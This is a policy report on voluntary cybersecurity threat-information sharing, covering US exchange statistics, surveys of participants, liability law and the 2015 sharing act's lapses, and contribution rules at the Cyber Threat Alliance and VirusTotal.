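The number of indicators depended on one or two large suppliers. In 2022 a federal agency that had supplied about 9 million indicators stopped sharing, citing unspecified security concerns about moving data out of its own system. The total fell by 92% in a year, although the number of participants fell by only 10%. Almost all of the drop was in the collection reserved for federal agencies, which shrank from about 9.5 million indicators to 0.4 million. Subtracting that collection from the totals leaves about 404,000 indicators in 2021 and 396,000 in 2022.

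The recovery in 2024 was just as lopsided. That March, a private cybersecurity platform joined and began passing on indicators from its customers. It added more than 4 million indicators to the public collection and more than 4 million to the federal one, making up 89% and 83% of their contents, respectively. Without it, the year's total would have been roughly 1.5 million instead of 10.3 million. The inspectors general of seven government bodies concluded in IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) that sharing had improved over 2023 and 2024. Sharing did improve, but the platform accounted for most of the increase in this exchange.

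The platform forwards what its customers have already given it, so they don't have to write a report or call a lawyer each time. They then share large numbers of indicators, as the ten-firm example would suggest.

The indicator counts are rough. The 2017 total of 1.7 million counts 332,389 indicators twice, because they were sent to private participants and were also among the 1.4 million sent to federal agencies. DHS OIG could not confirm CISA's figures for 2019 or 2020. The counts also don't distinguish stale indicators from current ones.

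### What Swiss members expected from sharing

The audits show how little most participants contributed but only partly explain why. Mermoud, Keupp and colleagues (2019) examined the reasons more systematically in *To share or not to share*, the journal version of the Swiss study, which asked all 424 MELANI members about their expectations and behavior. MELANI's deputy head sent out the anonymous questionnaire in October 2017, and 262 members (62%) responded. Some skipped questions, so the main results cover 188 people.

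MELANI is a good place to study voluntary sharing because Swiss law didn't require anyone to share. A member posts a warning on an internal message board, and others can comment on it. If two members want to exchange more details, they arrange to meet in person, perhaps over lunch. Members can also limit a warning to MELANI's staff or to selected peers in their industry.

The survey measured how frequently members shared by asking them to rate their agreement with five statements, such as "I frequently share my information security knowledge with MELANI", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 2.68, a little below neutral. It also measured what Mermoud and colleagues call intensity, by asking members to estimate how often they commented on a warning when they had the chance. The average answer lay between "rarely", meaning less than 10% of the time, and "occasionally",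 meaning about 30%.

Mermoud and colleagues then tested which expectations went with more sharing, taking account of age, sex, education, industry and length of membership.

| What the member expected | Frequency of sharing | Intensity of response |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing takes a lot of time and effort | Lower | Lower |
| Other members will help in return | Higher | Higher |
| Sharing will bring higher pay, a bonus or job security | Higher | No clear link |
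| Sharing reduces the risk of security incidents | No clear link | Higher |
| Colleagues' knowledge is reliable and useful | Higher | No clear link |
| Sharing improves one's standing among members | No clear link | No clear link |

Only effort and the expectation of help in return were linked to both measures. The link between effort and commenting was the clearest in the study. This may be because a comment can start a longer exchange. A busy manager who replies to a warning may then be asked to meet over lunch and share documents.

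Members who rated the effort of sharing one point higher on the five-point scale scored about 0.23 points lower on sharing frequency, while those who rated their colleagues' knowledge one point higher scored about 0.30 points higher. Most members' ratings were within a point of the average, so these expectations account for only a small part of the variation in how often members share.

MELANI's members cared about getting help in return, which fits the repeated game better than the single exchange. They cared no less when they trusted their colleagues' knowledge. That trust did weaken the link between sharing and personal rewards such as pay, but most members didn't expect such rewards anyway.

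The survey measures trust with four statements about whether colleagues' security knowledge is reliable, effective and useful. Mermoud and colleagues dropped a fifth statement, about whether colleagues would take advantage of what a member shared, because it didn't fit statistically with the rest. So the survey shows that members share more often when they think their colleagues are competent. It provides almost no evidence about fear of betrayal, which is what people in the field usually have in mind when they talk about trust.

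Among members, industry made no clear difference to how much managers shared. The working paper describes finance as the most engaged sector, but the survey doesn't show bankers sharing more than other members with similar expectations. Financial firms may just have joined sooner. The survey didn't record the size of members' firms, so it can't be used to test Gal-Or and Ghose's prediction that large firms share more.

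Because the survey took place only once, it can't show what causes what. Managers may share more because their colleagues seem knowledgeable, or they may have learned how much their colleagues know by sharing with them. The answers are also self-reported, and nobody checked them against the message board.

### How security officials ranked their reasons

In the ENISA study, Robinson and Disley of the research institute RAND Europe asked more directly which of the many incentives and barriers in the academic literature matter most to people who take part in sharing groups. They used a Delphi exercise, in which experts give their opinions separately, see the combined results and then judge again.

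Robinson and Disley first compiled lists of 23 incentives and 24 barriers, and 15 security professionals scored each item from 1 to 5 in an online survey. In July 2010, participants at a workshop in Brussels discussed the scores and then voted. The final ranking came from this workshop. Robinson and Disley grouped the results, also drawing on nine interviews and earlier research.

| Importance | Incentives | Barriers |
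|---|---|---|
| High | Cost savings; useful, good-quality information | Poor-quality information; risk to reputation; poor management of the group |
| Medium | Trust; privileged information from government; clear rules; freedom for representatives to decide what to share, with their company's support | Unsuitable participants; fear of legal or regulatory action; leaks; large groups; benefits that go to others; government secrecy; poor decisions about security spending; habits of rivalry |
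| Low | Subsidies; influence with government; cheaper insurance; better reputation; expert analysis; personal values | Freedom-of-information requests; cost of taking part; loss of competitive edge; competition law |

Much of what theorists worry about hardly concerned these participants. They said they did not think about free-riders when deciding whether to join or share, and a few gave helping others as a reason to share. They weren't much worried about losing a competitive edge, although they didn't want sales or marketing staff in the room.

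Participants considered possible damage to their company's reputation one of the main barriers, but the chance to improve it was not much of an incentive. The Swiss survey also found no link between sharing and the hope of better standing, though it asked about members' own standing in the group rather than their company's reputation. A consortium that wants more contributions would probably do better to protect contributors' reputations than to give out awards.

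Participants ranked cost savings first but had little proof that the savings existed. Robinson and Disley heard several stories of groups helping their members through an attack, but found no solid figures on what membership is worth. Workshop participants said that belonging to a group didn't by itself earn a company a cheaper insurance policy, which suggests that insurers weren't convinced either.

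The ranking is fragile, and Robinson and Disley don't claim that it applies to all sharing groups. The sample was only fifteen people, and the discussion changed the results considerably. Expert analysis did well in the online survey but got no votes at the workshop. Among the barriers, the failure to count benefits to other firms dropped from third place to a medium or low position. People may have changed their minds for good reasons, or a few confident speakers may have persuaded the rest. The study is from 2010, before much of today's automated sharing existed.

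### Which predictors have the best evidence

Both studies questioned people who already took part in sharing groups, so they provide much less evidence about why firms abstain. Suppose 100 firms could join a consortium, and 60 stay out because they can't spare anyone to attend. A survey of the 40 members would find that staff time is hardly a problem. This may be why the ENISA participants ranked the cost of taking part so low. Robinson and Disley suspected that smaller organizations would have answered differently.

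The Swiss survey has the same problem. Respondents rated three statements about whether sharing protects an organization, and none had an average score below neutral. Managers who think sharing is pointless presumably either never joined or didn't answer. A survey of members therefore can't show whether that belief keeps firms out.

US auditors have trouble getting feedback even from current participants. For its 2025 report, DHS OIG asked 135 participants for feedback on AIS. Only 10 replied, all private organizations, and they found it useful. The organizations that had left since 2020 could probably have said more about its problems.

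The evidence is better on what makes members share than on what makes firms join, because it lacks a comparison of members with non-members. To make that comparison, researchers would need to start from a list of eligible firms.

The factor with the strongest evidence is the value a firm expects to receive. Swiss members shared more when they expected help in return, the ENISA participants put information quality near the top of both lists, and users of the US exchange complained about indicators they couldn't act on. These three groups are quite different but broadly agree. In earlier interviews that Robinson and Disley review, participants also said they shared partly because they expected information of equal value later.

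The evidence for staff time is the next strongest. Staff time was linked to both measures in the Swiss survey, and the technical problems at AIS are another form of the same burden. Its low ranking in the ENISA study is only weak evidence against it, given who took part. The evidence on firm size is much weaker. Large firms usually have more security staff, and the ISACs' difficulty in recruiting small organizations suggests that this matters for joining, but it doesn't show that large members contribute more than small ones.

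Trust is probably important too, but researchers have measured it less well. The Swiss result concerns confidence in colleagues' knowledge and applies only to how often members share. The ENISA participants gave trust a medium ranking. Robinson and Disley's interviewees and the earlier studies they review recommend building trust through small groups, regular meetings and a stable membership. The advice is plausible and comes from experienced people, but nobody in these studies compared groups that followed it with groups that didn't.

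Evidence on regulation is weak and mixed. In October 2015 the White House budget office told federal agencies to help set up automated sharing within 12 months, and a White House memorandum in January 2016 stressed the importance of using AIS. Yet only two participants of any kind contributed in 2017, and the number of federal participants later fell from 52 to 18. Instructions without enforcement evidently achieved little, even inside the government. For companies, the threat of regulation may work better than an order to share. Some ENISA participants said that voluntary groups let an industry show it could act responsibly without further rules. Mermoud and colleagues warn that people forced to share may send irrelevant or outdated information, but their survey covered only voluntary sharing. The legal protection in the 2015 sharing law did not prevent the later decline in AIS participation,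 though participation might have been even lower without it.

There is least evidence on whether a past attack makes a firm more likely to join. One of Robinson and Disley's interviewees described an industry that formed a sharing group after a wave of phishing, in which criminals use fake messages to steal passwords or install malicious software. Workshop participants thought that a serious incident could make senior managers aware of such groups, and that those managers might then tell their staff to take part. Both accounts are believable, but neither study compared firms that had suffered an attack with firms that hadn't.

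## Does fear of legal liability keep firms from sharing?

In the ENISA study, security professionals ranked fear of legal or regulatory action as a medium barrier to sharing. Their companies' lawyers might have ranked it higher, because a lawyer gets little credit when a warning protects another bank but may well be blamed if that warning turns up in a lawsuit.

### What a bank's lawyer might object to

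Suppose the criminals in the fake-invoice example got further before anyone stopped them. The bank's security team drafts a report for other banks. They include the address of the criminals' server and attach the invoice email, which shows the names of some customers who also received it. They add that the criminals copied 20,000 customer records and that staff had ignored an alarm three weeks earlier. The bank's lawyer could raise six objections.

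Customers whose records the criminals copied may sue, often in a class action, where a few people sue on behalf of everyone affected. The line about the alarm would help them show that the bank was careless. Shareholders could also use it to argue that managers neglected security or kept quiet about a problem they knew of. Errol Weiss, security chief of Health-ISAC (the health industry's center), says in Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA 2015 Receives Extension, Offering Brief Relief for Cyber Information Sharing* that in-house lawyers raise the danger of class actions.

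A company that shares its customers' names could break privacy law, which limits who it may give personal data or private messages to. Some of the relevant laws are criminal. In CyberScoop's *Here's what could happen if CISA 2015 expires next month*, Michael Daniel, head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, mentions the Stored Communications Act and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

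The bank may also lose legal privilege by sharing the report. What a client tells its lawyer in confidence is privileged, so the other side in a lawsuit can't demand to see it. Companies often have lawyers direct the investigation of a break-in partly for that reason. If the bank then sends the findings to its competitors, a court may rule that the findings are no longer confidential.

If the report goes to a federal agency, anyone may ask for a copy under the Freedom of Information Act, and states have similar laws. A competitor or an attacker could learn about the bank's weaknesses this way.

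The agency may also regulate the bank, or pass the report to another agency that does. *Restoring America's Cyber Shield* (Tews, 2025) describes companies' fear that a report meant to help others could end up in an investigation by the Securities and Exchange Commission or the Federal Trade Commission.

Finally, the other banks are competitors. Antitrust law forbids competitors from fixing prices or dividing up customers, and rivals that regularly exchange confidential information can look suspicious even if they never discuss either.

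Most of the legal risk comes from the customers' names and the line about the alarm. The server's address, which other banks need most urgently, adds hardly any. So fear of liability gives firms one more reason to share indicators but not accounts of their own mistakes.

### The 2014 antitrust statement

The two US antitrust agencies, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, addressed the antitrust objection to sharing between competitors in a joint policy statement on April 10, 2014. They said that "properly designed cyber threat information sharing is not likely to raise antitrust concerns", as Braverman (2014) reports in *FTC, DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement Encouraging Private Sharing of Cybersecurity Information*.

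Mondaq's *DOJ and FTC Issue Policy Statement on Sharing Cybersecurity Information* summarizes the agencies' reasoning. Threat data is highly technical and very different from the price and output information that competitors need to collude. Sharing it also reduces costs, which eventually benefits customers. The agencies still expected safeguards against the exchange of competitively sensitive information, according to Cadwalader's *DOJ and FTC Release Joint Antitrust Policy Statement* (2014). One such safeguard would be keeping sales staff out of meetings, which the ENISA participants wanted anyway.

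Venable's *FTC and DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing Cybersecurity Information* (2014) points out that the statement gave companies no liability protection and no safe harbor, which is a guarantee that conduct within certain limits is legal. Braverman notes that the statement left liability under privacy laws unchanged. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argues in a policy brief that Justice Department guidance left companies too dependent on prosecutors' discretion, though the brief was making the case for the law that followed (FDD, 2025).

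Ari Schwartz of the Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, says that before 2015, sharing groups often spent months, and in extreme cases years, debating antitrust agreements and privacy rules (Friedman, 2025, *Cybersecurity Coalition emphasizes info-sharing process enhanced by CISA 2015*). But many groups did reach agreement. When Congress passed the 2015 sharing law, FS-ISAC had existed for 16 years and FIRST for 25. Legal doubts evidently made consortia slower to set up but did not prevent them.

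### What the 2015 sharing law covers

The law, found in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, allows companies to share threat indicators and defensive measures (techniques for detecting or blocking an attack) with each other and the government, even where another law would forbid it. To qualify, a company must share for a cybersecurity purpose and keep the data secure. It must also check each indicator or use software to remove any personal information it knows is unrelated to the threat, such as the names of a bank's customers.

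The definition of an indicator is fairly broad. The Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024) lists examples such as malicious addresses, malware found before it ran, and a flaw a software publisher finds in its own product. A company may even describe the kinds of files that thieves took, to warn similar companies.

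But the information must be "necessary to describe or identify" a threat or a vulnerability. The fact that staff ignored an alarm for three weeks probably isn't, although other banks might learn more from it than from the address. The bank could still share it legally in most cases, but without the law's protection.

For information that qualifies, the protection depends on who receives it:

| Legal fear | Sharing with other firms | Sharing with the federal government |
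|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit over the act of sharing | Courts must dismiss it | Courts must dismiss it if the firm used the Department of Homeland Security's channel, with narrow exceptions |
| Lawsuit over the break-in itself | No protection | No protection |
| Privacy law | Does not prevent sharing, if the firm meets the conditions above | The same |
| Loss of privilege | No specific protection | Sharing does not give up privilege |
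| Public-records request | Rarely arises | Exempt from disclosure |
| Penalty from a regulator | No specific protection | Regulators may not use the information against lawful conduct |
| Antitrust claim | Exempt | The exemption concerns exchanges between firms |

The law removes much of the legal risk, but it leaves a large gap because it doesn't prevent lawsuits over the break-in itself. Customers can still sue a bank for losing their records, though not for warning other banks. Weiss wants Congress to add more explicit protection for companies that share information about incidents, because in-house lawyers worry that class-action lawyers will use that information against their companies.

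The protection against regulators is also weaker than it looks. Under the U.S. Code, it covers lawful activities and steps a company takes to meet mandatory standards. If ignoring the alarm broke a security rule, the bank probably couldn't rely on this protection. Agencies may also use shared information when writing new security rules.

The antitrust exemption doesn't permit price-fixing, boycotts, or exchanges of customer lists or competitive plans. This limit matters to AI developers who want to coordinate on more than defense.

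The law doesn't require firms to share or to act on warnings, and it doesn't make them liable for staying out. It also gives federal agencies no power to withhold indicators from companies that contribute none, according to the U.S. Code, so the government's exchange, AIS, can't use it to require contributions. That may be one reason so few AIS participants supplied indicators. Fear of liability is unlikely to be the main reason, because all of them could have used the law's protection.

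### Two lapses

Congress gave the law an expiration date because some of its powers raised serious concerns at the time, according to an article in Lawfare, a site on law and national security. The law expired on September 30, 2025, the day before the federal government shut down. The bill that ended the shutdown revived it on November 12, but only through January 30, 2026. It lapsed again until February 3, when a new extension renewed it through September. DiMolfetta reports in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026) that another funding bill moved the date to December 11. That was still the expiration date on November 23, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

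The lapses are a rough natural experiment. If firms share mainly because the law protects them, they should have shared less while it was lapsed. The second lapse is too short to show anything, because the law expired on Friday, January 30, and was back in force on Tuesday. The first lasted about six weeks, which gave lawyers time to react.

The table compares what people expected with what they later reported. It draws on the articles above, the trade news site Cybersecurity Dive, and Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

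| Who | When | Sharing between firms | Sharing with the government | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emily Park, Senate committee staff | July 2025, forecast | Total flow may fall by 80–90% | Part of the same total | CyberScoop |
| Amy Shuart, Business Roundtable | August 2025, forecast | Most of it would stop | Not separately discussed | CyberScoop |
| Michael Daniel, Cyber Threat Alliance | October 2025, forecast | Likely to continue for now | Some companies will suspend some of it | Cybersecurity Dive |
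| Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC | November 2025, observation | Almost no effect among members | Companies less willing | Infosecurity Magazine |
| Shane Tews | November 2025, claim | Total has fallen by 80% | Part of the same total | Tews |
| Michael Daniel | October 2026, observation | Not "too much change" overall | Not separately discussed | Roll Call |

### Where the 80 percent figure comes from

On November 17, 2025, Tews wrote that companies were sharing "an estimated 80 percent" less threat information because the law had expired. The article gives no source for the figure and doesn't mention that the law had come back into force five days earlier.

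The same figure had appeared on October 8, a week into the lapse, in Goodwin's *CISA 2015 Lapses With Reauthorization Uncertain* (2025). The law firm attributed it to "some analysts and political staffers" and listed it among the risks of a prolonged lapse.

The earliest version seems to come from Emily Park, a Democratic staffer on the Senate's homeland security committee, who said at an event in July 2025 that the law's expiration might bring "maybe an 80 to 90% reduction" in raw flows of threat information. The law was still in force, so this was a forecast, and Park also hedged it with "roughly" and "potentially" in the same sentence. CyberScoop noted at the time that the figure was higher than most warnings. In March 2026, the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, still described it as one legislative staffer's estimate (CNAS (2026)).

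Nobody appears to have measured such a fall. Somewhere between July and November, a guess about the future became a statement about the past.

Park's forecast wasn't absurd, though, because it concerned raw volume. If lawyers had stopped the platform that dominated the government's exchange in 2024 from sharing, total volume would have dropped by about 85%, even if every other company had kept sharing as before.

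### Why firms kept sharing with one another

Weiss's account is the best evidence of what happened during the lapse. He told Infosecurity Magazine that the lapse had almost no effect on sharing among Health-ISAC's members, which had grown steadily for years. He had a motive to report a collapse, because he wanted Congress to make the law permanent or renew it for at least 10 years. His account covers only one center and includes no figures, but he was in a good position to notice a large drop.

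Other legal support remained in place. ISACs told CyberScoop that exchanges between companies also rest on guidance from the Justice and Homeland Security departments. Daniel thought companies weren't very worried about antitrust investigations in the near term. Anything they had shared before the law expired stayed protected, and a proposed Senate bill would also protect what they shared during the lapse. Members may have expected Congress to fix the problem soon, so the lapse is weak evidence of what would happen if the law disappeared for good.

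A count of warnings could also miss a change in their content. Goodwin advised companies to consider sharing only factual, non-privileged information that wouldn't damage their reputation. A bank that followed this advice would still send the server's address but leave out its analysis of how the criminals got in. Goodwin also suggested joining an ISAC, so it evidently didn't see membership itself as much of a legal risk.

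The uncertainty may have discouraged newcomers more than existing members. At the start of the lapse, Schwartz told Cybersecurity Dive that more lawyers would get involved and everything would slow down, "particularly new sharing agreements". A year later, Daniel thought the law's uncertain status might have kept organizations from starting to share or sharing more. This is plausible because an existing member's lawyers have already approved the arrangement, while a prospective member's lawyers have to consider what happens if the protection ends in a few months. But it is hard to check because a firm that decides not to join leaves no record.

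### Why sharing with the government suffered more

Weiss said that "the real hit" was to companies' willingness to share threat information with the federal government. This is to be expected, because when the law ended, companies lost protection against public-records requests and against regulators who learn of a failing. Both are dangers mainly when a company sends information to an agency.

It is hard to know how much of the change was due to the law, however, because the lapse coincided almost exactly with the government shutdown. Just before the lapse, Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cuts Imperil Private Sector Cybersecurity Cooperation* (2025) reported that the agency CISA had also lost funding. Weiss said staff cuts had affected officials whom security professionals knew and trusted, and companies may not want to send sensitive reports to officials they don't know.

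Weiss also saw government sending back less information, and named the lapse as only one of several causes. Companies that receive less have less reason to contribute, so the decline could continue even after Congress restores the protection. CISA told the inspector general that it would consider closing its exchange if the law expired and the number of indicators fell sharply, so a lapse could do lasting damage.

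Some companies avoid direct contact with the government. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* describes groups of companies that share among themselves and let their sector's sharing organization send information to the government. This arrangement may reassure a company that doesn't want to be named as the source.

### The fight over renewal

Thirty-five business groups asked Congress on November 1, 2026, to renew the law for 10 years as part of the annual defense bill. The Business Roundtable, which represents the chief executives of large US companies, led the effort. According to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026), the groups argue that AI systems can now find and exploit software flaws so quickly that defenders have very little time to respond. They say defenders therefore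 have to warn one another faster, which depends on legal certainty.

The 2025 lapse gives this argument little support where companies already share with one another. The argument is stronger for new agreements and for sharing with the government. Legal review can take days, and if attackers can exploit a new flaw within hours, even a short delay matters more than in 2015.

Daniel would prefer a medium-term renewal, which would give Congress time to update the law for AI. He thinks the law's definitions already cover much of what companies will need to share, but he would like them to mention distillation attacks, in which someone copies an AI model by training another model on its answers.

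The House version of the defense bill includes the 10-year renewal, but the Senate version doesn't. The main obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, the Republican chairman of the homeland security committee, whose stated objection has little to do with companies' liability. Paul believes the agency CISA pressed social media companies to censor posts about elections and COVID-19, though its leaders at the time denied this. He will support a long renewal only if it restricts what the government can do about online speech. Gary Peters, the committee's top Democrat, has accused Paul of confusing the law with the agency, which has the same initials.

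Senior cybersecurity officials in the Trump administration have also asked for a straightforward extension. Paul was one obstacle to renewal in 2025. Democrats also blocked a House funding bill that would have renewed the law, because they opposed the bill's spending cuts.

### What mandatory reporting may change

Companies may soon have to report serious attacks to the government even if their lawyers object. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which became law in March 2022, will require covered organizations to report an incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it occurred, and to report a ransom payment within 24 hours. Poireault (2026), in *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*, cites an estimate that about 316,000 organizations will have to comply. By comparison, the voluntary exchange had 87 non-federal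 participants in 2024.

The duty begins only when CISA's final rule takes effect. The agency missed a legal deadline in October 2025 and then a target of May 2026. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the rule went to the White House for review on October 1, 2026, and was still there on November 10. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. The rule could increase or reduce voluntary sharing, but there is no evidence yet because it has not taken effect.

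CIRCIA's reporting rule might displace some voluntary sharing because the same few people handle both. In the first three days of an attack, a security team would have to contain the damage, preserve evidence and write the official report, while a warning to other firms has no legal deadline. Lawyers may also want to hold back a hurried warning in case it contradicts the official report. Companies that answer to several regulators have even less time. Sean Cairncross, the White House's national cyber director, says "a lot of attention" has gone into fitting the rule into existing requirements (Federal News Network, *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, 2026).

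On the other hand, a company that has already written a report could adapt it for its ISAC with little extra work. It would also have less to fear from telling its peers about an incident already known to the government. CIRCIA exempts the required reports from public-records requests and limits their use as evidence in enforcement actions. According to the copy of the statute on CustomsMobile, a legal reference site, the exemption also covers incident reports that companies submit voluntarily, and submitting either kind of report does not waive legal privilege.

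Frank Balonis of the security company Kiteworks told Poireault that these protections don't cover the underlying incident or the answers a company gives under subpoena. A company that fails to report may face a subpoena or a referral to the Justice Department, so company lawyers will probably give CIRCIA more attention than they gave voluntary exchanges.

The official reports go to CISA and help other companies only if CISA quickly passes on the technical details. In November 2026 it introduced a more detailed reporting form, which should help it recognize when several incidents belong to the same campaign. But participants in its voluntary exchange have long complained that indicators arrive without enough background to act on. The rule would also leave out much useful information. For example, a bank that blocks a fake invoice before anyone opens it probably has no incident to report, even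 though its warning could help another bank avoid one.

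## How do direct competitors come to share, and what stops free-riding?

Legal protection removes one reason for a company to withhold information, but it doesn't give the company a reason to help its competitors. The Congressional Research Service pointed this out in December 2014, when Congress was considering earlier versions of the 2015 sharing law that would have settled some legal issues.

### What a company could lose by warning a rival

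Suppose a bank spends $200,000 investigating a break-in and then tells other banks how to prevent the same attack. The other banks get the same protection for free. The first bank loses any security lead it had, but that costs it money only if customers choose banks for their security. Probably few customers do, because few can judge how secure a bank is.

The bank has also revealed the break-in, and customers and investors may hear of it. The cost of that is hard to estimate. The Congressional Research Service cites academic research that found lower share prices after breaches, but also a newspaper article on how well Home Depot and JPMorgan were doing after theirs.

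A company that sells security products mostly reports attacks on its customers, so it has less to confess than other companies do. But threat data is part of what it sells. If an antivirus company tells its competitors about a new virus, their products will soon catch it too.

Security vendors used to take this danger seriously. *Happy 9th Anniversary, CTA*, from Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, Unit 42, recalls that collaboration between major vendors was almost unheard of in 2014. In SecurityWeek's *Endpoint Security Wars*, Andy Patel of the antivirus company F-Secure says that his company had used machine learning since 2006 but kept quiet about it so that competitors wouldn't start their own research.

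Michael Daniel, who runs the Cyber Threat Alliance, thinks vendors give away less by sharing than they fear. In Palo Alto Networks' *Frenemies With Benefits* (2025), a podcast interview, he argues that virtually nobody makes money from threat indicators themselves. Customers pay for what a vendor does with them, such as improving its product or service. Two vendors that pool their indicators can therefore both improve their products and still have plenty to compete over. In *How Threat Sharing Hones Your Competitive Edge* (2025), Daniel adds that no single company sees all malicious activity, so even a large vendor has something to learn.

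His interviewer, Michael Sikorski of Palo Alto Networks, thought a few companies might sell indicators, though none as large as the alliance's members. Those few are right to worry and would be sensible to stay out. Daniel's job includes recruiting members, so his argument needs some support from what vendors have done. Gal-Or and Ghose also predicted that close rivals would share, but their reason was that sharing softens price competition.

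### The Cyber Threat Alliance

Four large security vendors, Fortinet, McAfee, Palo Alto Networks and Symantec, formed the alliance informally in 2014. They made it a non-profit in early 2017, with Check Point and Cisco joining as founding members and Daniel, previously President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, becoming its president. He describes it as something like an ISAC for the security industry. Governments can't join, because the alliance didn't want to look as if it were doing their bidding.

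The alliance has a contribution rule, which the ISACs described earlier lack. Computerworld Australia's *Cyber Threat Alliance says it’s good to share* (2017) explains how it worked in the first year. Software gave each submission a score:

- 5 points for an observable, such as a malicious address or file, that the alliance had not seen before
- 10 points for each piece of context, such as the group probably behind an attack or the industry it targeted

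Every member had to earn at least 10,000 points a day. It could do this by sending 2,000 new addresses without any explanation, or 400 new addresses with two pieces of context each. Members earn twice as many points for each piece of context as for the address itself, which gives them a reason to supply the background that users of the government's exchange, AIS, complained was missing. In return, each member gets its own copy of the shared database, which updates every five minutes by default.

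No bank could find 2,000 new malicious addresses a day by hand. A large vendor's products run on many computers and collect such data automatically, so the vendor can probably meet the quota with little effort.

The minimum has since changed. SOCRadar, a threat intelligence company that joined as an affiliate member, describes a weekly requirement. *How threat intelligence is shared between vendors*, a forum thread that quotes the alliance's membership page, says that affiliate members pay more than contributing members and can run for the board. The higher fee doesn't exempt them, since all members must meet their minimum, according to the ISAO Standards Organization.

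Sikorski, who sits on the alliance's board, says that members earn points and then "get to stay in the club". This implies that members that keep falling short can lose their place, though it is unclear how quickly, or whether the alliance has ever expelled anyone. The launch announcement, as printed by The Hans India (2017), also described a milder incentive, in which members would eventually get more access if they contributed more valuable data. It isn't clear that this ever happened. Daniel said later in 2017 that all contributing members had access to the platform, and in 2025 that the alliance treats its members equally.

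Other rules address worries about competition more directly. Every meeting opens with an antitrust statement, and members may not discuss products, prices or future plans. Members also share their research with one another under embargo a few days before publishing it. The vendor that did the research still gets the publicity, while the others have time to protect their customers. Sikorski finds this especially useful because, when a competitor publishes a discovery, he has to say quickly whether his own company's customers are protected. The head start also matters for security because attackers often start copying a newly published technique within two or three days.

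The alliance more recently adopted a policy on discussing flaws in a competitor's product. A member may publish research on how attackers exploit such a flaw, but should tell the competitor beforehand and avoid sensationalism. The competitor can't veto the research. Without some agreement of this kind, rivals might immediately use a vendor's admission of a flaw in their advertising.

A scoring system based on new observables can't reward a company for reporting that it has found nothing, even when that report is useful. When the WannaCry ransomware spread around the world in 2017, defenders spent the first few days searching for the emails they assumed had carried it. The alliance brought its members together on a call, and none of them had seen such an email, so they started looking for another explanation.

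Membership has grown slowly. The alliance had 12 members in 2017, when Daniel said another 20 or 30 companies were in the process of joining. It had 20 in October 2018, according to Biometric Update's *NEC joins Cyber Threat Alliance*, and 23 around the time of its 2019 board election, according to ChannelPro Network. SC Media's *Cyber Threat Alliance CEO and former White House cyber czar on playing* later reported 26, when members had shared 100 million observables. These totals don't show whether any members left. Companies are still joining, including Uppsala Security (2026), which tracks cryptocurrency crime and became a member that August.

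AIS is free and has no quota, and in 2018 only 9 of its 252 participants contributed. The Cyber Threat Alliance had 20 members that October and required all of them to contribute. They could receive about 65,000 packages of threat data a day, according to The Paypers' *NEC joins Cyber Threat Alliance for sharing cyber threat information*. That is almost 24 million a year, while AIS shared 4.4 million indicators in 2018. The contribution rule explains only part of the difference, because security vendors collect threat data for a living and most companies don't.

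### VirusTotal changes its rules

VirusTotal shows the effect of a contribution rule more clearly, because it introduced one after companies had become used to free-riding. It is a Google service, not a consortium, but it depends on competing companies that take part voluntarily. Anyone can send it a suspicious file. It runs the file through more than 50 companies' scanners and reports which scanners flag it as malicious. In exchange, the companies receive the files to improve their products.

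By 2016 some newer vendors were using the scanners' verdicts on VirusTotal without contributing a scanner. A vendor could block any file that ten established scanners had flagged and do little analysis itself. Executives on both sides of the dispute told Reuters that some companies relied on the database completely and didn't want to share their own analysis for fear of being found out (Firstpost, *Software security suffers as upstarts lose access to virus data*, 2016). Some of the same newer vendors were telling customers that the older products were out of date. The older vendors were angry, and according to SecurityWeek, VirusTotal feared they would withdraw their scanners, without which it would have had no verdicts to offer.

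On May 4, 2016, VirusTotal announced in *Maintaining a healthy community* that scanning companies would have to put their own scanners on its public site to get other companies' verdicts through its automated service. New scanners would also need certification or independent reviews that followed the practices of the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an industry body. Companies that refused could still get the suspicious files, but not the verdicts.

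Reuters named four companies affected by the rule. Their first responses appear in the Reuters story and in statements by SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks (2016).

| Company | First response | Scanner on VirusTotal |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Negotiated with VirusTotal | August 2016 |
| Palo Alto Networks | Said it did not rely on the verdicts and that customers would notice nothing | March 2017 |
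| SentinelOne | Objected, and replaced the verdicts with another provider's data | March 2017 |
| Cylance | Had given up access two weeks earlier so as not to share its technology | July 2017 |

Within 14 months, all four companies had contributed. CrowdStrike (2016) announced its scanner on August 25. Menn (2016) reported that day in *CrowdStrike, other cybersecurity firms integrating industry cooperative* that SentinelOne and Cylance still had no plans to follow. VirusTotal (2017) welcomed Palo Alto Networks on March 7, SentinelOne on March 15, and Cylance on July 6.

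The companies often contributed only part of their technology. Palo Alto Networks built a scanner specifically for VirusTotal and doesn't sell it. The scanner looks for files it already knows to be malicious. SentinelOne insisted in 2016 that it "never was, and never will be" a scan engine, because its product watches what a program does while running, but it later supplied a machine-learning engine that judges files without running them. The rule got these companies to contribute something useful while keeping their most valuable methods to themselves, which is probably why it worked.

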